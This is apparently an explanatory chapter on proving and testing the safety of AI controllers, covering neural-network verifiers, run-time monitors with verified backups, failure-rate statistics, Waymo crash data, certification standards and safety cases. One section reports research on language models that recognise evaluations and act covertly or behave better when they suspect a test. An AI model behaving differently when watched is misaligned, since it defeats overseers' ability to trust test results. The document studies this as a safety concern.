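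The range usually comes from measurements. If the tilt is 1 degree, the command is −0.5 and the next tilt is 0.7, the unknown number must be (0.7 + 0.5)/1 = 1.2. A measurement at zero tilt gives no information about the number, because any number times zero is zero. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* proves a version of this in Lean: one exact measurement determines an unknown number only if the quantity that number multiplies is not zero.

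Sensor error distorts the estimate more when the tilt is small. An error of 0.04 degrees changes the estimate from 1.2 to 1.24 when the tilt is 1 degree, but from 1.2 to 1.6 when the tilt is 0.1 degrees. A good controller keeps the platform almost level, so its everyday records are poor evidence about the plant model. Engineers may have to disturb the platform on purpose to learn more.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

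Now let a neural network replace the formula u = −0.5x. A network with thousands of parameters is too complicated to put into the calculation by hand, but the proof may need only a bound on its output. Let N(x) be the network's command, and suppose someone shows that N(x) differs from −0.5x by at most 0.06 for every tilt between −1 and 1. Then

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.7|x(k)| + 0.06

From 1 degree, the next tilt is at most 0.76 degrees, so the platform stays in the range where the bound applies. The limit on its tilt then falls towards 0.2 degrees, because 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.2. To prove a property of the platform, the engineer now has to bound the network's error over a whole set of inputs.

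Trying a million inputs would leave gaps between them. Verification tools instead pass the whole range through the network, layer by layer. Many networks consist of weighted sums and the function relu(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a tiny one, with x between 0 and 2:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

The simplest method, called interval bounds, computes a range for each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the second term lies between 0 and 1. The difference then lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. But the true range is only 0 to 1, because the second term is zero up to x = 1, giving y = x, and beyond that y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The computed range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

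Loose bounds can prevent a tool from proving a true property, although they cannot make it prove a false one. For example, the network meets the requirement y ≤ 1.5, but an upper bound of 2 is too high to prove this, so the tool returns "unknown". In a deep network, the excess can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

Better tools use bounds that depend on x. For x between 0 and 2, relu(x) equals x, and relu(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. So y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0. These bounds match the true range of y, which is 0 to 1.

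In larger networks, such bounds usually remain somewhat loose. The tool then splits the problem, for example into inputs that make a particular relu positive and inputs that make it zero, and bounds each part separately. This method, called branch and bound, can settle cases that a single set of bounds cannot, but each split can double the number of parts. A network with 300 relus could in principle need 2^300 parts, a number with 91 digits.

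### What current verifiers can settle

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the situation, one output for each of the five possible advisories, and 300 neurons in six layers. Researchers specified ten properties that the advice should have over whole ranges of situations. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

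*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from an annual contest between verification tools. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. They proved the property held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47.

The 2026 contest compared 13 tools on 24 regular sets of problems and 6 extended ones. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines input-dependent bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows the best result on five of the sets.

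| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Property to settle | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | Advice follows a rule over a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | Certifies safety in control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system never leaves the certified region | 12 of 12 |
| Collins RUL | Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate responds sensibly to changed inputs | 62 of 62 |
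| cGAN | Draws a road scene and estimates the distance to a vehicle | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimate stays near the distance requested | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label | 160 of 200 |

The 94% does not predict how often a tool would succeed on a new network, because researchers chose these problems and time limits for a contest. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers. In an earlier trial, it had taken more than 100 seconds or run out of time on 36 of those 60. The number of parameters alone does not make a problem hard. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel.

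A verdict of "proved" from these tools deserves less trust than one from a Lean kernel. A tool that reports a violation must return the input that causes it, which anyone can run through the network, but a tool that reports a proof need not return anything to check. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, yet on the regular problems eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94.

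False proofs are also hard to detect. The organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample, so they include problems whose answers they know in advance and problems with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

An AI did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck had no recorded errors on the regular problems, which is encouraging but does not prove that its method is sound. Ladner and colleagues hope that the contest will eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have little reason to care who wrote Vibecheck, as is already the case with Lean proofs.

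A property that only just holds in the proof may also fail on the device because of rounding. Many verifiers model arithmetic with exact real numbers, while a chip keeps a limited number of digits.

Most of the contest's properties concern a single pass through a network. Proving that an ACAS Xu network gives the right advisory does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. The Cersyve problems come closer to covering what happens after a controller acts. Each combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a learned certificate into one network, and the verifier checks whether the certificate holds at every state in a bounded region. Six of the 12 certificates held and six failed.

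Another set of problems involves checking whether a Lyapunov function decreases while a small neural network flies a four-rotor drone (quadrotor). For simplicity, the researchers replaced the drone's equations with a second neural network trained to approximate them. Whether a proof about this system holds for a real drone also depends on how well the second network imitates one.

### Lyapunov functions proposed by an AI

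No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write down a candidate V. They had few solved problems to train it on, so they made more by choosing a random V and then building equations under which it never increases. This is easier than finding V from the equations, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product.

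They tested the model on 60,412 random polynomial systems with two to five equations, after removing those that a simple test showed to be unstable. With 50 guesses per system, the best model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of them. A standard algorithm found one for 0.7%, and LyzNet, the best earlier AI tool in the comparison, found one for 2.1%. LyzNet was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for stability near the target, not from every starting point. Nobody knows how many of the systems are stable, so the number of solvable cases the model missed is also unknown.

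Wrong guesses do little harm because a program checks each candidate. These systems run in continuous time, so V's rate of change must never be positive. For polynomial systems, the program tries to write V's rate of decrease as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. In the platform example, V falls at each step by x² − 0.49x² = 0.51x², a positive number times a square.

When Alfarano and colleagues ran this checker on functions known to be correct, it rejected none but ran out of time on 4.7%, even with an hour for each. For systems that are not polynomial, the best model found functions for 12.7% of cases, but the checks are weaker. One is a numerical search, and the other covers only a chosen region around the target.

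The researchers also put 1,000 verified answers back into the training data, which raised the success rate on new polynomial systems from 9.6% to 11.9%. This carries less risk than training against a fallible grader of written proofs, because persuasive wording cannot make an inequality true. One program can likewise learn the certificate and another check it when the certificate is itself a neural network, as in the Cersyve problems.

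### What resists proof

A self-driving car should stop for pedestrians, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show one, so a verifier has no property to prove. Researchers substitute a property they can define. They take a photograph with a known label and require the network to keep giving that label when every pixel changes slightly. One network in the 2026 contest classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but it was provably correct on only 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. Another problem set considers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Fog would change an image of a pedestrian far more than either of these tests allows.

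Researchers can also replace the camera with a generative network. In one set of problems, an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene, and produces the camera's view. Together, the generator and the controller form a network with four inputs, few enough for a verifier to handle. The proof covers every view the generator can produce from those inputs, but it doesn't cover wet taxiways if the generator never produces them.

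*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends specifying safety for the whole vehicle when nobody can specify it for the object detector. A rule such as "stay at least a metre from every person" refers to positions, which equations can describe. This solves the problem of stating the requirement, but the proof still needs an assumption that links the camera to those positions, such as that the detector finds everyone within 40 metres. The evidence for that assumption has to come from tests.

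Engineers have equations for wear and delay, but both can change after the proof is finished. If wear leaves the platform's motor with less than 40% of its intended effect, the tilt grows, because at exactly 40% it stays constant (1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1). The platform still settles if the controller acts on the tilt from one or two steps earlier, but a delay of three steps makes it unstable. If someone then holds the platform at 1 degree and lets go, it swings through level to about −1.75 degrees by the eighth step, and each later swing is larger.

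Other people's behaviour is harder still to put into equations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours, rather than predicting one, and proving safety against all of them. This can make the controller very cautious. If a pedestrian might move at up to 3 metres a second in any direction, someone standing a metre from a car's path could step into it in a third of a second. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared could go no faster than about 1.7 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, to be sure of stopping in that time. Proving that a faster car is safe requires assuming that pedestrians will not move in some of these ways, and a pedestrian may violate that assumption.

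### A verified controller in reserve

When engineers cannot verify an AI controller, they can pair it with a simpler controller that they have verified. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a monitor checks each of the AI's commands and switches to the verified controller if the system gets too close to a safety boundary.

Suppose tilts beyond 2 degrees are unsafe, the motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and the AI may choose any of them. Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates the next tilt, 1.2x + u. If it lies between −2 and 2, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller u = −0.5x takes over for that step. At a tilt of 0.5, a command of 1 leads to a tilt of 1.6 and goes through. At a tilt of 1.5, the same command would lead to 2.8, so the backup issues −0.75 instead and the tilt falls to 1.05. In the model, the platform never passes 2 degrees whatever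 the AI does, so this guarantee doesn't require proving anything about the AI.

But the monitor and the backup both depend on the plant model, so one error in the model can disable both. If the real number is 1.6, the monitor allows a command of 1 at a tilt of 0.8 degrees because it predicts a tilt of 1.96, but the platform goes to 2.28. The backup cannot bring it back, because even the strongest command is too weak to reduce the real platform's tilt beyond about 1.67 degrees. The model puts that limit at 5 degrees.

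Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong. At a tilt of 1 degree with a command of −0.5, the model predicts that the next tilt will be 0.7 degrees, so a reading of 1.1 is an immediate warning. The system then has to respond safely, which rules out switching off the controller of a moving car. Their outline for an autonomous vehicle instead uses a backup controller, which has fewer requirements to meet and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

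For the platform, the controller u = −x would be a better backup. It shrinks the tilt for any plant number between 0 and 2, provided the tilt is at most 1 degree, so that the motor can deliver the full command. The monitor would have to hand over control earlier, which would leave the AI less room to act. This still assumes that the sensor measures the tilt correctly and that the switch happens in time.

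### The case for building AI systems around proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from machinery to AI in general. Their "guaranteed safe" AI system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not. The AI itself can remain opaque. Their examples range from translating programs between two languages to stabilising the climate.

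Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system that could do great harm. They point out that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an AI might behave well only when it detects a test. A proof covers every input the model allows. They add that regulators and the public can dispute a written specification and its assumptions more easily than a company's opaque safety procedures. They also expect each new system to take less work to check once good specifications and tools exist.

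The main objection to such proofs is that nobody can prove the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so the guaranteed probability for an hour is about 96% if ε is one in a million, but practically zero if ε is one in a thousand.

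The calculation is correct, but the value of ε has to come from measurement or judgement. The calculation also suits occasional surprises better than a lasting error. If the true number is 1.6 and the model uses 1.2, the platform departs from its model at every step. For an error like this, the engineer needs the probability that the true number lies in the range the proof covers. If the measurements support only 95% confidence in that, even a flawless proof cannot justify more than 95% confidence that the proved property applies to the platform.

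Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a guarantee has to cover everything the world might do, while a plan has to work only in the circumstances that arise, and whoever carries it out can correct mistakes along the way. A controller can also work without an accurate model, as u = −0.5x does when it levels any platform whose number is between −0.5 and 1.5 without containing an estimate of that number.

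Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A reviewer who sees the value 1.2 written in the model can ask how it was measured. But some methods need fewer assumptions than others. Switching on the real platform and watching it for 25 steps would expose the growing tilt without any plant model, though it would not cover every load or gust of wind. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests and proofs should be used together, and describe their proposal as one part of a wider portfolio.

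The proposal is most persuasive where the world model is small and people can check it. When the task is translating a program, the world model consists mainly of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do, although the specification can still contain errors, as any software specification can. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modest early uses, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. In a system for stabilising the climate, most of the scientific disagreement would be about the world model. A proof could show that a plan is safe according to one climate model, but scientists would still have to decide whether to believe that model.

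## Testing an AI controller and certifying it for use

A proof about a controller depends on assumptions that only measurements can support. An engineer can also test the controller by running it for many hours and counting the failures. Even if there are none, the failure rate may still be well above zero, and for the rarest and worst failures, no practical test can show that the rate is low enough.

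### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a controller fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

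p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on a controller's failure rate is 1%, because a controller that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A proof grader that rejects all 300 wrong proofs in a test might therefore still accept one in a hundred, though its actual failure rate could be far lower.

One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. For a device that runs continuously, n is the number of hours tested instead of the number of trials.

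| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one device |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| At most one per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| At most one per 10⁹ hours | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 years |

The last row shows the usual aviation target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft. Testing 10,000 devices at once would still take 34 years, and the result would apply only to the version tested.

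In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also considered two possible shortcuts. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need far too much testing.

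The other shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of the program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if just one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both will fail together once in 10⁸ hours, which is ten times the target rate. Showing by experiment that such coincidences are rare enough would take another test of billions of hours. Language models that grade proofs raise the same problem when they tend to miss the same errors.

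Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities to represent what an assessor should believe. If the assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after T hours without failure the chance of another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An assessor who ends up confident in a failure rate of one in 10⁹ after a test of ordinary length must have had strong reasons for that confidence before the test began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of software reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

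### Miles without a death

Road deaths are a less demanding target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a fleet would have to cover

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years.

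A good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over the distance, so it has only a 5% chance of passing with none. A fleet twice as safe passes 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes even more driving. The random error in a count of k deaths is about √k, so this precision requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

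The largest published record comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not settle the question about deaths. Their calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

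Waymo instead compares more common outcomes with the rates for human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The figures imply about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. That is strong evidence for the fleet as a whole, but the evidence for a single city can be much weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so the 3/n limit is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, above the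 human rate of 0.22. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta is therefore not enough to show that the cars are as safe there as human drivers.

The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, including old cars and cars with drunk drivers. Waymo takes the human crash rates from police reports, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Its cities also get almost no snow. Its cars can ask a remote human for advice, so the record reflects both the software and the people who support it.

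Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing a car full of expensive sensors with an average one mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. The breakdown by crash type counts against this explanation. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, but Waymo's smallest reduction was in front-to-rear crashes with injuries, with 48% fewer than expected, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles also found a large advantage over recent car models, although Waymo collaborated on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

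Outside researchers have reached broadly similar results with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, studied about 50 million Waymo miles. For crashes of the kind people would normally report to police, it found a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

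The IIHS could calculate these rates only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, and other companies are not required to disclose theirs. Raw crash counts are no substitute, because US rules require Waymo to report any physical contact. Its cars were in 797 such crashes in six months, but the IIHS judged that only 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes it reviewed would normally have been reported to the police. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. This is a fair warning about what averages leave out, but it does not explain away a large fall in injuries.

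### When the 3/n limit does not apply

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose engineers test the levelling platform for 3,000 hours without a failure, but always indoors. If buyers use it outdoors for one hour in a hundred, and it fails in every outdoor hour, the true failure rate is ten times the limit of one per 1,000 hours. More indoor testing would lower the calculated limit without making the platform safer. Engineers therefore record the conditions in which people will use a device and test it in those conditions in the same proportions, or forbid use in conditions they have not tested. Waymo's record similarly supports claims about surface streets in five cities, but much weaker ones about freeways or snow.

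The system also has to stay the same. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly the count starts again at zero. Infobae puts Waymo's driving at about two million driverless miles a week. At that rate, a single software version would take more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo pools the miles of many software and hardware versions, which is reasonable for measuring the programme's effect on road safety so far but provides much less evidence about the newest version. For new versions, Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case. Wear and a changed environment can also make old results irrelevant, even if the code stays the same.

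Trials also have to be independent. Suppose a simulator runs 100 road scenes 100 times each, and every run of a scene gives nearly the same result. The engineer has 10,000 runs without a failure but not much more than 100 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, not 0.03%. In the field, a thousand cars with the same software driving through the same fog are closer to one trial than a thousand. The cars may also all fail on the same morning, which is worse for a city than the same number of failures spread over a year.

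### Systems that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Even ordinary software can break this assumption. In the 2010s, Volkswagen diesel cars were found to contain code that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions while they ran. A small neural network whose only input is the platform's tilt cannot do this, because it returns the same command for the same tilt wherever it is. A language model that controls equipment by reading instructions, logs and messages has many more clues about whether it is being tested.

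In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models did better on transcripts of agents using tools, which are closer to a controller's work than chat is.

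Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13% of the transcripts from an automated auditing tool included remarks by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour became somewhat more common. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained the o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, which cut covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the model was less likely to act covertly when it believed it was in a test, so part of the fall may not carry over to real use.

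All these models date from 2025, so the percentages do not apply to current ones. Counting only stated suspicions of being tested also misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

The effect on the limit is easy to calculate in the worst case. Suppose a system recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. Only n(1 − r) trials then provide any information, so the limit becomes

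3 / (n(1 − r))

If the system recognises 90% of tests, the upper limit on its failure rate after 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, no number of trials can set a limit. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, and monitoring real use avoids the problem if the system cannot tell when it is being monitored. OpenAI has proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

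### What aviation certifiers accept

Regulators approve aircraft software without billions of hours of testing because they also look at how engineers built it. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), sets five levels according to the harm a failure could do, from A (loss of the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). At the higher levels, engineers must write down every requirement, trace each one to the code that meets it and the tests that check it, and explain any code that no requirement calls for.

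Level A also demands a thorough form of test coverage. Suppose an alarm should sound when an aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result by itself:

| Low? | Wheels up? | Flaps up? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
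| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in height, the first and third only in the wheels, and the last two only in the flaps.

The aviation software standard DO-178C does not produce a failure rate. It gives no guidance on predicting one from development records because, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes it, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Certifiers therefore accept that a disciplined process makes dangerous faults rare, although they have not measured how rare. Aviation's good safety record supports that judgement, but the record comes from conventional software.

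Neural networks fit this scheme badly. For example, the code for the tiny network y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) branches only where relu tests whether a number is positive. Testing the inputs −1 and 2 therefore exercises every branch but reveals almost nothing about the outputs in between. An engineer also cannot trace a requirement such as "turn away from the other aircraft" to particular weights among thousands.

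The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore written guidance for machine learning, and published the second issue in 2024. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and estimate how well performance carries over to new data. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications.

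An international committee of engineers has been writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft when EASA's consultation opened. It initially covers only models that finish learning before approval, so a system cannot change after its tests, though it may still meet new conditions.

### What the road-vehicle standards cover

Road vehicles have several standards because a car can be dangerous in several ways. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. A higher rating brings stricter requirements. An AI driver complicates the rating of control, since there may be nobody to take over.

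A camera system can also miss a pedestrian in low sun even when every component works as designed. Under ISO 21448, which covers such dangers, developers look for the situations that trigger them, reduce the known ones, and argue that those still unknown are rare enough. That argument needs test mileage, so the 3/n limit applies to it too.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components, including how developers choose data, look for gaps in it and monitor a model after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard and expires unless ISO renews or replaces it. UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It gives long lists of hazards the case should cover, but does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate.

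| Standard | Edition or stage | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | 2011, the established basis for aircraft software | Did engineers build and test the code to its requirements? |
| EASA guidance | Second issue 2024; formal version out for consultation from November 2025 | Do the data and tests represent the intended use? |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in late 2025 | How should developers build a machine-learned aircraft component? |
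| ISO 26262 | Second edition 2018; a third in preparation | What happens when something breaks? |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | What happens when nothing breaks but the system misjudges? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Is the AI component good enough for its part in the vehicle? |
| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023 | Does the whole argument for safety hold up? |

Committees revise these documents every few years, so a developer has to confirm which edition a customer or regulator accepts. Aviation authorities approve a design before it carries passengers, whereas US carmakers certify their own vehicles and have mostly followed the ISO and UL standards voluntarily. A claim that a car "meets ISO 26262" may therefore rest on the manufacturer's own assessment. Even a perfect assessment would cover faults but not poor judgement.

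### A safety case for the platform

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case brings together different kinds of evidence. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

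Suppose a company wants to use the levelling platform, controlled by a neural network, to carry equipment in a laboratory. The company's main claim is that in this laboratory, with loads up to 5 kilograms, the platform tilts beyond 2 degrees less than once per 1,000 hours. All the evidence below is invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model, a tilt within 1 degree stays within 1 degree | Each step leaves at most 90% of the tilt, plus 0.06 degrees of network error and 0.04 of vibration, so at most 1 degree | A verifier's bound on the network and a Lean proof of the inequality | A bug in the verifier; rounding on the chip |
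| The plant number lies between 1.0 and 1.4 | A heavier load raises the number, so measuring the platform empty and full covers the loads between | 60 platforms measured, all within range | Up to 5% of platforms could be outside the range; motors wear |
| Vibration rarely exceeds 0.04 degrees a step | The recordings cover normal working days | 300 hours without a larger jolt | Larger jolts could come as often as once in 100 hours |
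| After a larger jolt, the backup controller keeps the tilt below 2 degrees | A monitor switches to a simple verified controller | 3,000 deliberate jolts without a failure | Up to 1 in 1,000 could defeat it; real jolts may differ |
| The complete platform meets the target | This tests the main claim directly | 3,000 hours without a tilt beyond 2 degrees | 95% confidence, for this software and this laboratory |

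The direct test only just supports the main claim, but the other evidence can support a stronger one. If larger jolts come at most once in 100 hours, and at most one in 1,000 defeats the backup, a jolt should cause a dangerous tilt no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that directly would take 34 years on one platform. The stronger figure depends on the assumptions that link the rows, such as that deliberate jolts resemble real ones and that the platform's plant number is within the range.

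Writing the argument out also makes it easier to see which evidence has to be redone when something changes. If the company retrains the network, it has to repeat the verifier's calculation and the 3,000-hour test, but it can still use the vibration recordings. If it moves the platform to a ship, the recordings no longer apply, but the proof about the model is unaffected. Doubts about the claims also add up, as they do for manuscripts that rely on one another. If the doubts do not overlap, 95% confidence in each of the first four claims gives only about 80% confidence in all four.

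A safety case cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to choose the threshold. For the platform, one failure per 1,000 hours might be fine with glassware but intolerable with a patient.

### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that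 the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they came to treat the work as paperwork.

Defenders usually reply that someone else should be made to attack the argument. A reviewer outside the team looks for facts that would defeat each claim, and the team has to answer in writing. They can add that test reports and checklists suffer from bias too, and that a written argument at least gives the critic something to attack. This reply is sound but incomplete. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser for failing to examine the case properly. A critic needs time, access to the evidence and enough power to stop the project.

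On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability. The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it for misbehaviour. The run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. The Indian Express points out that the proposal covers only training, not the use of a finished model.

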